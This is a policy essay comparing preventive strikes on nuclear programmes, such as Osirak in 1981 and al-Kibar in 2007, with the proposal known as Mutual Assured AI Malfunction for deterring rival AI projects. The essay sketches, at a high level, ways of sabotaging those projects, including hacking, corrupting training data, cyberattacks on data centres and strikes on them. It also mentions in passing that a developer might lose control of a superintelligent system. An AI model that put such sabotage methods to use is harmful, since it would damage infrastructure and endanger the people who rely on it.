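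Only four countries without nuclear weapons have had their programmes attacked, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The Allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany between 1942 and 1944. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Israel bombed Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States struck Iraqi sites in 1991, 1993 and 1998. Iraq also fired missiles in 1991 at the Dimona reactor in Israel, which by most accounts already had nuclear weapons, but the missiles missed by a wide margin. Much of the evidence from these attacks is therefore about Iraq.

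Some cases are also hard to classify. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only attacks meant to delay a nuclear weapon, but Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. They treat Osirak as a peacetime strike, although Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948.

### When states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is a statistical study of when states attacked nuclear programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. It found that a state was more likely to do so if it had previously been in violent conflict with the target state, if the target's government was highly authoritarian, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

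The estimated coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. It is positive, so past violence goes with more attacks, but it is on the statistical model's own scale and is not a probability. Two standard errors either way gives a range from about 0.8 to 4.9, so the link is unlikely to be chance, but its strength is very uncertain. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures. That rules out a computing error, but the result might still change if someone classified a few cases differently.

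Fuhrmann and Kreps attribute the link to a government's fear that a neighbour it has already fought will use a bomb to settle whatever they fought about. Fuhrmann's contrasting case is Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was among the last governments to consider normal relations with Israel. He argues that Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. The contrast with Iraq is one of degree, since Algeria gave Arab forces some support in 1967 and 1973, and the standard dataset does not list Iraq as a participant in the 1967 war because its part was too small.

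In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. But both countries bombed Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026) describes the second campaign. In *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* (2025), Eisenstadt thought it was unclear how much damage the June strikes had done, and reported fears that they would strengthen Iranians who wanted a bomb.

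The finding about regime type is harder to interpret. Every non-nuclear state on Fuhrmann's list of targets was undemocratic. Several democracies also built or considered building a bomb, but Britain, France and Australia were American allies, which protected them whatever their form of government. Democracies with hostile neighbours were less secure. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian installations in 1984. Fuhrmann and Kreps also think that fears about authoritarian nuclear powers "tend to be overblown", so the finding is better evidence of what attackers fear than of what their targets would do.

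### Nobody has tested public threats separately

None of these studies includes public threats as a separate variable. Fuhrmann writes that Baghdad "did not help its cause" by making hostile statements, but this is part of his narrative about Osirak, and he did not measure such statements across cases. A history of war records what states did, and two governments can have divergent interests without either threatening the other. These studies therefore do not test whether declared intent predicts danger beyond what past conflict and regime type predict.

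Adding threats to the statistics would show whether threats attract attacks, but not whether they predict danger. To test that, a researcher would have to record what leaders said, before anyone knew the outcome, in every state that started a nuclear programme, including those nobody thought of attacking. The researcher could then check whether governments that made threats were more likely to build a bomb or use force than equally hostile governments that made none. States that threaten each other have often fought each other too, so there might be too few cases to tell whether threats predict danger independently of past wars.

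Theorists of cheap talk would expect a weak connection between a state's public statements and the danger it poses, and the connection could even be inverse. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes how Iran concluded after October 2023 that brandishing its nuclear programme could invite an attack, and tried to lower tensions while quietly advancing its work on weapons. An analyst who judged danger by public statements would have become less worried as that work advanced.

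### Whether attacks delay a bomb

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. It found evidence that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes, Osirak and the one in Syria. Because Osirak is half of the evidence, citing their finding as independent support for the claim that Osirak worked would be circular. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) likewise credits both raids with setting back "nascent nuclear programs", which is easier to defend for Syria than for Iraq.

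Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, was more pessimistic. He reviewed attacks on nuclear, chemical and biological programmes and concluded that limited strikes were generally ineffective, for two reasons. First, attackers often hit programmes that were not close to producing a weapon, or did not exist. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a factory in Sudan on weak evidence that it made chemical weapons. Second, targets prepared for attack. In 1991 coalition forces carried out nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical facilities, and generally hit what they aimed at. But Iraq had dispersed and hidden a great deal, and American government auditors later wrote that the goal of eliminating these capabilities "was not even approximated".

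Reiter and Fuhrmann sometimes describe the same attack so differently that one seems to count it as a success and the other as a failure. Fuhrmann writes that an Allied air raid in November 1943 set back heavy-water production in Norway by a few months. Reiter replies, in effect, that the raid made no difference, because German scientists had made errors that would probably have kept them from building a bomb anyway. Both can be right, since a raid can delay heavy-water production without delaying a bomb. They also disagree about the American missile strike of January 1993 on an Iraqi enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah. Fuhrmann says it significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic programme, while Reiter says the programme was already dormant. Reiter has the better argument here, because Iraq gave up its nuclear work under inspections and sanctions after the Gulf War.

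Delay may also be the wrong test for some attacks. The United States fired on Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. *Civil Nuclear Coercion* (2025), a conference paper prompted by Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, argues that states attack such sites to influence the other government's behaviour. Such a strike could succeed without delaying the target's weapons work.

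Reiter preferred diplomacy, noting that by one count 21 states had voluntarily given up nuclear weapons or the ambition to have them. That comparison probably makes diplomacy look more effective than it is, because governments that agree to stop may have wanted a bomb less than Saddam did. Reiter published his review in April 2006, before the attack that least fits his conclusion.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

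In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern Syrian province of Deir al-Zor. Syria had not declared the site to the IAEA or announced any plan for a bomb. It bulldozed the ruins and said the site had been a conventional military base. By 2011, according to The Jerusalem Post, the IAEA thought the building had "very likely" been a secret reactor, but it could not confirm this while President Bashar al-Assad remained in power.

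Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that the building was a reactor. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said Syria had "almost completed" it and that the type was very efficient at making material for weapons, according to Reuters' *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*. The inspectors also found a plant that had made the reactor's fuel, and about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Unlike Iraq in 1981, Syria had made its own fuel, and nobody was inspecting the reactor. The evidence of capability was much stronger than for Iraq, although Syria had announced nothing. Even so, Grossi said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

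Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked the United States to bomb Syria's reactor. President George W. Bush refused, and wrote in his memoirs that attacking a sovereign country with no warning or "announced justification" would cause severe blowback. Israel then bombed the reactor without either, and Fuhrmann writes that few leaders condemned the attack. In 1981 Israel had published a justification that cited an alleged Iraqi threat, and the Security Council condemned that attack unanimously. Quoting an enemy's threats therefore seems to have had little effect on how other governments reacted. The secrecy of the site probably mattered more, because Syria denied having a reactor and so could hardly protest its loss, while Iraq could complain that Israel had bombed a reactor under safeguards.

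Syria is not known to have started anything like Iraq's covert programme afterwards. The new government had strong reason to expose what Assad had hidden, and accounts of the IAEA's findings mention the fuel plant and a storage site but no replacement reactor. Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026) reports that the agency's board closed the file on 9 September 2026. But the strike had not removed the uranium, which remained in Syria for almost nineteen years without the IAEA finding it.

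Several differences between the two countries could explain why Iraq expanded its programme and Syria apparently did not. Israel did not acknowledge the Syrian raid until 2018, partly to avoid retaliation, according to The Times of Israel's *Secret Syrian nuclear reactor bombed by Israel in 2007 was almost complete* (2026). Its silence let Assad pretend that he had lost nothing important, which helps explain why he did not strike back. It explains less well why Syria apparently did not rebuild, because a government can rebuild in secret even after a public humiliation, and Saddam gave his order to build a bomb privately. Syria's own silence is a weak explanation for the same reason. It spared Assad from having to live up to a boast, but it would not have stopped him from trying again.

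Syria's failure to declare al-Kibar may also have made another large project riskier. Iraq had used its good standing with the IAEA as cover after 1981, but Syria had no such standing after 2007, because the agency spent years asking about the site. That scrutiny did not lead inspectors to the hidden uranium.

Money and expertise are a more convincing explanation. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that both countries relied on foreign help when Israel attacked them. But Iraq had oil revenue and enough scientists to try enrichment by itself, whereas Syria had needed North Korea to build its reactor. The civil war that began in Syria in 2011 would also have made rebuilding extremely difficult. It cannot explain why Syria had not started rebuilding in the three and a half years before the war, when Saddam had put Jafar to work within three months of the Osirak raid. With two cases and so many differences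 between them, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed, so al-Kibar does not establish that a silent strike prevents rebuilding.

### The attacks that never happened

A government usually attacks only if it expects to succeed and can accept the consequences, so the record of attacks leaves out most of the hard cases. Fuhrmann also describes attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. The table lists six of the programmes those governments considered attacking and what became of each.

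| Programme | Who considered an attack | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | United States | Early 1960s | First test in 1964 |
| Israel | Egypt | 1967 | Widely believed to have nuclear weapons |
| South Africa | Soviet Union | 1970s | Built weapons in secret, then gave them up |
| Pakistan | India | 1982 to 1987 | First test in 1998 |
| India | Pakistan | 1984 | Had first tested in 1974; tested again in 1998 |
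| North Korea | United States | 1994 | First test in 2006 |

All six ended up with nuclear weapons. Other states have bombed the programmes of four countries that had no nuclear weapons at the time (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria), and as far as anyone knows, none of the four ever built one. This doesn't show that bombing works, because Germany lost a world war, Iraq had to accept inspectors after losing another war, and Syria's state fell apart. The programmes in the table were also often harder or more dangerous to hit than those that were bombed. In North Korea, American planners worried about concealed and deeply buried facilities, and Reiter cites a 1995 estimate that a general war could kill up to 100,000 Americans.

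Israel had better conditions in 1981 because Iraq had put its most important equipment in one place and, according to *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action*, Iraq's war with Iran limited its ability to hit back. The bargaining model in *Replication Data for: Unfair Fights* implies a general pattern in which preventive conflict becomes more likely when one side starts out much stronger than the other.

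The statistical evidence seems to contradict this. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), an earlier version of their article, challenged the idea that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers. Yet Fuhrmann reports that India decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because officials expected international condemnation. The prospect of retaliation or condemnation may have little effect on whether a frightened government considers an attack, but often determine whether it goes ahead. So few governments have gone ahead that statistics could easily miss this effect.

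Invented numbers show how far selection can distort the record. Suppose there are 20 nuclear programmes. Five depend on a single site, and a strike on one of these has an 80 per cent chance of causing a long delay. The other 15 are dispersed, and the chance is 20 per cent. If governments attack only the first five, they will succeed about four times out of five. The average for all 20 programmes would be

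(5 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.2) / 20 = 7/20 = 35 per cent

A government would badly misjudge an attack on a dispersed programme if it put the chance of success at 80 per cent when the true figure was 20.

Wartime attacks may distort the record in the opposite direction. A state already at war has less to lose by bombing a site it knows little about, so its failed attacks may make a carefully chosen peacetime strike look less promising than it is.

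Easy targets may also be getting rarer. Reiter argues that Iraq, North Korea and Iran all learned from Osirak to scatter and conceal their facilities. Syria hid its reactor but still put it in a single building that Israel could destroy in one raid.

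## What would trigger an attack under proposals to deter AI projects

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could stop one another from seeking world dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempted it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies data for training AI systems. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

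The idea of bombing data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, predates MAIM. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to stop the training of more powerful systems. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes his view that members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The trigger he proposed was a breach of the agreement's limits, even by a country that had not signed it. MAIM can work without an agreement, but each state then has to decide for itself when a rival has gone too far.

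### Why a rival's project would count as a threat

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, it might develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might even undermine nuclear deterrence, leaving its rivals unable to defend themselves. They expect rivals to treat such a project as a threat to their survival whatever its owner promises. For example, an American assurance of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

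They think a state would most plausibly get that far ahead through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. This might turn a country's small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years. The country might also lose control of what it had built, so even its allies would have reason to object.

The response would begin with espionage. A state might hack an AI company's internal messages or its employees' phones to find out what the company was building. It could then secretly sabotage the project by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong without interference, so the company might not realise it had been attacked. A more open cyberattack could disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station. The next step would be physical attack, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and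 Wang consider probably unnecessary, and the last would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds the assassination of leading researchers and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across much of the United States. He thinks the milder actions are far more likely. Iraq's programme had been the target of both sabotage and murder before the raid.

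Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that AI projects are already vulnerable enough for such deterrence to arise by default, but that states would have to work to keep it stable. Each side must know that the other is ready to sabotage its projects, and must understand the order of escalation well enough not to mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. They advise states to build data centres far from cities and not to bury or fortify them, since even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. Governments would also have to keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might not be deterred. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint over what it calls "threats of preventive war".

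Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a strategic situation and not calling for attacks. But they also recommend ways to maintain it, and Delaney accordingly separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the claim that it should. The prediction, in his version, requires three things. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. It must then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. The United States must back down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first a 70 per cent chance, and each of the others 60 per cent if the earlier conditions hold:

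0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent

These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the prediction depends little on declarations. An American announcement might raise the first figure by alarming Chinese leaders. But Delaney bases that figure mainly on his expectation that China will become more aware of AI as the technology improves, which could happen without an announcement.

### How a state would recognise a bid for dominance

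MAIM is supposed to deter any state's "aggressive bid" for sole dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. They do not define an aggressive bid by what a government says or by how much computing power it uses.

Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how a state might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly thought its opponent was training the world's most advanced system there. The opponent might have encouraged the mistake by hiding its work. Leaders could also underestimate a rival's AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI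 Race* (2026), they are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. A government that does so will probably not attack, whatever its rival announces.

The most specific trigger Hendrycks and Khoja offer is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" in that case. They reject "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, as a trigger because the term, which usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, is too vague. Delaney finds recursion vague too, because companies can automate research and add computing power gradually, with no single step alarming enough to provoke an attack. All three agree that an imprecise threat can still deter. That may be true, but a vague trigger also leaves more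 room for a mistaken attack.

A foreign government would look for recursion mainly in a company's research, computers and internal messages. Hendrycks and Khoja also infer hostile intent from conduct. They think a state that hardens its data centres, refuses inspection and carries on despite minor sabotage gives its rivals "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions". This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a government that only feared further sabotage would also harden its data centres, and might refuse inspectors to protect military or commercial secrets.

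They do use public statements, but as evidence of what AI companies plan to do. To show that most leading companies are preparing for recursion, they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman said that progress would be very different if AI could do a decade's research in a year or a month. Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help make smarter ones.

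Amodei's sentence comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay in which he argued for keeping advanced chips from China. He presented the durable advantage only as a possibility, and it would have belonged to the United States and its allies, not to Anthropic. The full passage is weaker evidence of a company's plan than the quotation alone, but it is more informative about rivalry between states because Amodei names the country that would fall behind.

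Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang read even more into an official American document. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Their paper describes such a project as having the "stated goal" of a strategic monopoly, meaning unchallengeable power for one state. The recommendation did not state that goal. A Chinese analyst might well infer it, but that would be a judgment about American motives.

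*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) similarly suggests that China's announced infrastructure spending, worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars after adjusting for price differences, "could be viewed as a first decisive move" towards a national superintelligence strategy. But data centres and power supplies also support ordinary businesses, just as a research reactor also makes medical isotopes. The announcement shows that China is spending heavily, but not whether it is seeking superintelligence or for what purpose.

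A state applying MAIM would consider both conduct and statements but give conduct much more weight. A declaration might lead it to investigate a project or help it guess the project's purpose, but it could attack without one, as Israel could under Begin's original wording. Boasts and peaceful assurances would usually be weak evidence, because a rival could easily make either one falsely.

Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption" and write of projects that a rival sees as "imminent threats". But they estimate that superintelligence would arrive months to years after a recursion began. Even then, someone would have to use it against the rival. Sabotage at the start of a recursion would therefore usually be classed as preventive. It would be closer to pre-emption if the process took only days or weeks, as one critic they answer suggests.

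Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not mention Osirak in the original MAIM proposal, and neither do Hendrycks and Khoja or Delaney in their essays. The proposal compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, while Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out general factors that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI.

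### What governments and companies have announced

The American government often describes its aim as dominance. President Trump's January 2025 executive order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", partly for the sake of prosperity and national security. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as global competitors raced to exploit the same technologies. Neither statement includes a threat to attack anyone, and both could refer to markets and general military strength rather than to superintelligence. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask what place China would have if American dominance were "unchallenged".

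Paraphrase can make such language sound more aggressive. In an interview with Hendrycks for Lawfare, the host, Kevin Frazier, said Vice President JD Vance had made clear at the February 2025 Paris AI summit that "yes, we are racing ahead". Vance actually said that the United States was the leader in AI and that his administration planned to keep it that way. Frazier's version fairly summarizes the mood, but it would be a poor quotation to use as evidence in a crisis.

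China's best-known official target dates from 2017, when its State Council, or cabinet, called for the country to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He presumably had the United States in mind, but he was objecting to exclusion and did not claim dominance for China. His words are no better evidence of China's private plans than Trump's are of America's, since a country that is behind has good reason to argue for sharing.

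OpenAI has announced something closer to the trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also said that it already had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the intern and set OpenAI's research priorities. If the 2028 system also worked under human direction, it would fall short of the fully autonomous research that Hendrycks and Khoja would deter. OpenAI's goal is not directed against any country, and a company does not speak for its government. But Delaney points out that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, so a foreign intelligence service would be foolish to ignore what they say.

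Two agreements made in September 2026 concern restraint. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on the 29th. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. It is voluntary, has no legal force, and concerns the companies' own conduct, not a foreign rival.

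Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Reuters reported that Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. China may have been avoiding suggesting that it was trying to build superintelligence, though the choice of name is weak evidence for that. Neither government announced an aim against the other.

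### Which statements resemble Israel's allegation

The table sorts the statements of ambition by what the speaker claimed to want. The accord and the dialogue do not belong in it.

| Kind of statement | Speaker | What the speaker said | Aim against anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial ambition | OpenAI, 2026 | It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | None |
| Commercial ambition | Altman | Progress would be very different if AI did a decade's research in a year or a month | None |
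| National leadership | Vance, 2025 | The United States leads in AI and plans to keep it that way | None stated |
| National leadership | China's State Council, 2017 | China should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 | None stated |
| Sole dominance | Trump, 2025 | American technological dominance should be "unquestioned and unchallenged" | Unnamed competitors |
| Sole dominance | Amodei, 2025 | A temporary lead for the United States and its allies might become durable | China, by withholding chips |
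| Threat to a named rival | None of these speakers | | |

The line between national leadership and sole dominance is unclear. Politicians may say "dominance" when they mean a large market share, and a country that leads for long enough may become dominant without having declared that aim. Amodei's statement is also a mixed case, because he was recommending a policy to a government he does not run.

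Israel's allegation in 1981 belongs in the last row, because the line that Begin attributed to *al-Thawra* named both the reactor and the enemy it was meant to be used against. The equivalent today would be Trump saying that a particular data centre was training a system to use against China, or Xi saying that one was training a system to use against the United States.

If one accepts the reasoning behind MAIM, claims to sole dominance come closest to Israel's allegation, because a state's success would leave its rivals defenceless even if it had never threatened them. Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". But a government that cited Trump's words to justify a strike would need evidence beyond his statement that he meant superintelligence, that an American project could soon achieve it, and that he or a successor would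 use it to subdue other countries.

Iraq openly declared its enmity towards Israel but denied wanting a bomb. American officials and companies openly say they want the most powerful AI, but they don't say in these statements that they would use it to attack anyone. A government that cited its rival's public statements to justify sabotage could therefore easily prove that the rival wanted the technology, but would find it much harder to prove that the rival intended to attack.

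## Where the comparison with an AI project holds and where it fails

Stargate UAE, an AI data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi, looks about as much like Osirak as an AI project can. An oil state is buying it from foreign companies, and the data centre needs advanced chips from the American firm Nvidia much as Osirak needed French fuel. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. The first phase will cost $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts are due to start up in 2026. In April, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, the Iranian armed forces issued a video warning that the unfinished site was a potential target.

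The resemblance is mostly physical. Iran threatened American-linked property during a war, apparently not because it feared what the UAE might do with AI. The projects MAIM is meant to deter would be in the United States or China, which are much less comparable to Iraq.

| Feature | Osirak in 1981 | Leading AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the statements | Officials and state newspapers | Mostly companies, sometimes governments |
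| Equipment | One large reactor with French fuel | Many data centres with scarce chips, and models that people can copy |
| Deadline | The reactor's start, which Israel expected in July or September | No agreed equivalent |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors and French technicians | No international inspectors |
| Rebuilding | Iraq had to learn a different route | Staff and copied models would survive |
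| Retaliation | Iraq had no bomb and was fighting Iran | The United States and China have nuclear weapons |

### Company boasts and state policy

Begin attributed a line to Iraq's rulers that seems to have come from a garbled editorial. A foreign intelligence service could make a similar mistake by treating an AI company's forecast as its government's plan. The heads of these companies have commercial reasons to promise a great deal, since they want to attract investors and recruits.

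Treating an AI company's statements as American policy would in one respect be a worse mistake than Begin's. Iraq's Information Ministry published *al-Jumhuriyah*, so the newspaper's editorials at least reflected what the government wanted people to read. American AI companies sometimes defy their government. *From battlefields to data centres* (2026), an opinion article in *Dawn*, describes how Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its Claude models, and Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, then called the company a "supply chain risk". Anyone who took Anthropic's statements for American policy at that moment would have been badly wrong.

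But the quarrel also suggests why a rival might not care who owns a data centre. The Pentagon wanted the technology enough to punish a refusal, and Dawn reports that American forces were already using Claude to help process intelligence for strikes on Iran. A Chinese planner could reasonably assume that Washington would take over a company's AI in an emergency, whatever the company had promised. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects the American government to become more involved if China starts sabotaging AI projects. He thinks China already behaves more like a single decision-maker. In the UAE, company and state are hardly separate. The president's brother is national security adviser and also controls G42, the firm leading the Stargate project there.

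Iran ignored the distinction in 2026, when it published a list of targets that included facilities of Microsoft, Google, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle and called such sites "functional extensions of adversarial power". That description is far too broad as a legal argument, since it would cover almost any large supplier, but it is more useful for predicting how a frightened government will think. An analyst judging whether a company's AI is a state threat would learn more from contracts, emergency laws and military use than from anything the company's chief executive says.

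Sabotage raises a different problem of attribution. Israel announced its raid on Osirak, but nobody proved who had blown up the reactor core in France two years earlier. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list this uncertainty as one way AI differs from nuclear deterrence, because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who is responsible.

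That is a fair answer about the cost of sabotage, but Hendrycks and Khoja also expect early sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line. A chip failure that looks like a manufacturing fault can't do this, because the victim would have to recognise the sabotage and have some idea what provoked it. An attacker who wanted to send a warning would therefore have to give up much of its deniability.

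### Iran's attacks on data centres in 2026

Until March 2026, arguments about bombing data centres were almost entirely theoretical. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The buildings suffered structural damage and lost power, and some took in water from firefighting. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments.

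WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report from the first days after the strikes, described the disruption as local and limited. AWS divides each region into at least three physically separate zones within 100 kilometres of one another, so that one can take over if another fails. The report also quoted Mike Chapple, an IT professor at Notre Dame, who warned that losing several data centres in one zone could leave too little capacity for the work.

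The damage turned out to be much worse. In April, trouble in a second Bahraini zone took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. It admitted that the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Reuters, in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). But since March AWS had been advising its Bahraini customers to move, and most had done so before the region went offline.

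Both sides of the argument about MAIM can cite the drone strikes on commercial data centres. A few drones put large centres out of action for more than six months, despite guards and fences. But most customers moved their work elsewhere, and an AI developer with a copy of its models on another continent would have lost computers and time, but not the models.

Iran's attacks on AWS data centres are poor evidence about whether a state would bomb a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes, and it aimed at Gulf states that hosted American bases. Nobody has suggested that the AWS sites were part of a bid for dominance. Iran was also already under attack, so it did not have to decide whether a data centre was worth starting a war over. China would have to decide that before a peacetime strike on the United States.

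### One reactor and many data centres

Israel destroyed Iraq's only large reactor in less than two minutes. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is similarly exposed. They argue that the data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney answer that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training to another one, and may increasingly be able to split the work between distant sites.

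The UAE's AI campus was originally to cover 26 square kilometres at one location. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, with air defences and some facilities below ground. The Straits Times reported that officials were also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was going as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that burying whole data centres is hard, so burying a few military computers would not refute them. Spreading the rest across the country would matter more, because an attacker would have to find and hit many more buildings.

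Imported chips also give their supplier less control than reactor fuel gave France. Osirak needed regular deliveries of fuel, so France could have shut it down by sending no more. Chips keep working for years after their maker stops selling to the owner, so an embargo can slow a project's growth but cannot turn off the computers already installed. Electricity is more like the fuel, since a data centre stops when the power does. But a rival cannot embargo American or Chinese power stations and would have to attack them instead.

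The hardest part of an AI project to destroy is the trained model. Developers store it as a file of numbers called weights, which anyone who has the file can copy. If a copy exists elsewhere, bombing the building where the model was trained achieves very little. Iraqi scientists also kept their knowledge after the Osirak strike, but that knowledge did not give them plutonium, whereas copied weights are much closer to a finished product. The weights still need chips to run on, and running enough AI systems doing research to speed up AI development would take a great many chips. This is the best reason to think that chips would still be a partial bottleneck even if the weights spread.

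A rival worried about an AI project can copy the model, an option Israel did not have with Osirak. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so keep up without attacking anything. An unsigned reply below their article argues that theft is a kind of sabotage under MAIM, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Delaney adds that China has fewer chips and so might get less out of the same model. Even so, a government that can steal a model has a weaker case for bombing the data centre as a last resort.

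### Whether AI has a date like the reactor's

Israel said it had to act before the reactor started, because bombing it afterwards would scatter radioactive waste over Baghdad. The closest visible equivalent for a data centre is its opening, which companies often announce in advance. But the harm an attack would do to civilians would grow gradually, as banks, hospitals and government offices came to rely on the site, so an attack the day after the opening would do no more harm than one the day before.

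A better match for Begin's deadline is the moment when developers finish training a dangerous model and copy its weights elsewhere. After that, an attack could no longer keep the model from existing. Waiting would make the attack less useful rather than more deadly, as it would have in Begin's case. Outsiders would also struggle to observe that moment. OpenAI has a public target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but that is a company's goal, and a government that planned an attack around it would be relying on a forecast that could be wrong by years in either direction.

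Hendrycks and Khoja's preferred trigger, an intelligence recursion, has no clear first day either, a difficulty Wildeford and Delaney call a "salami slicing problem". The critic David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, in which case rivals might also have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could then agree on an earlier trigger with a wider safety margin.

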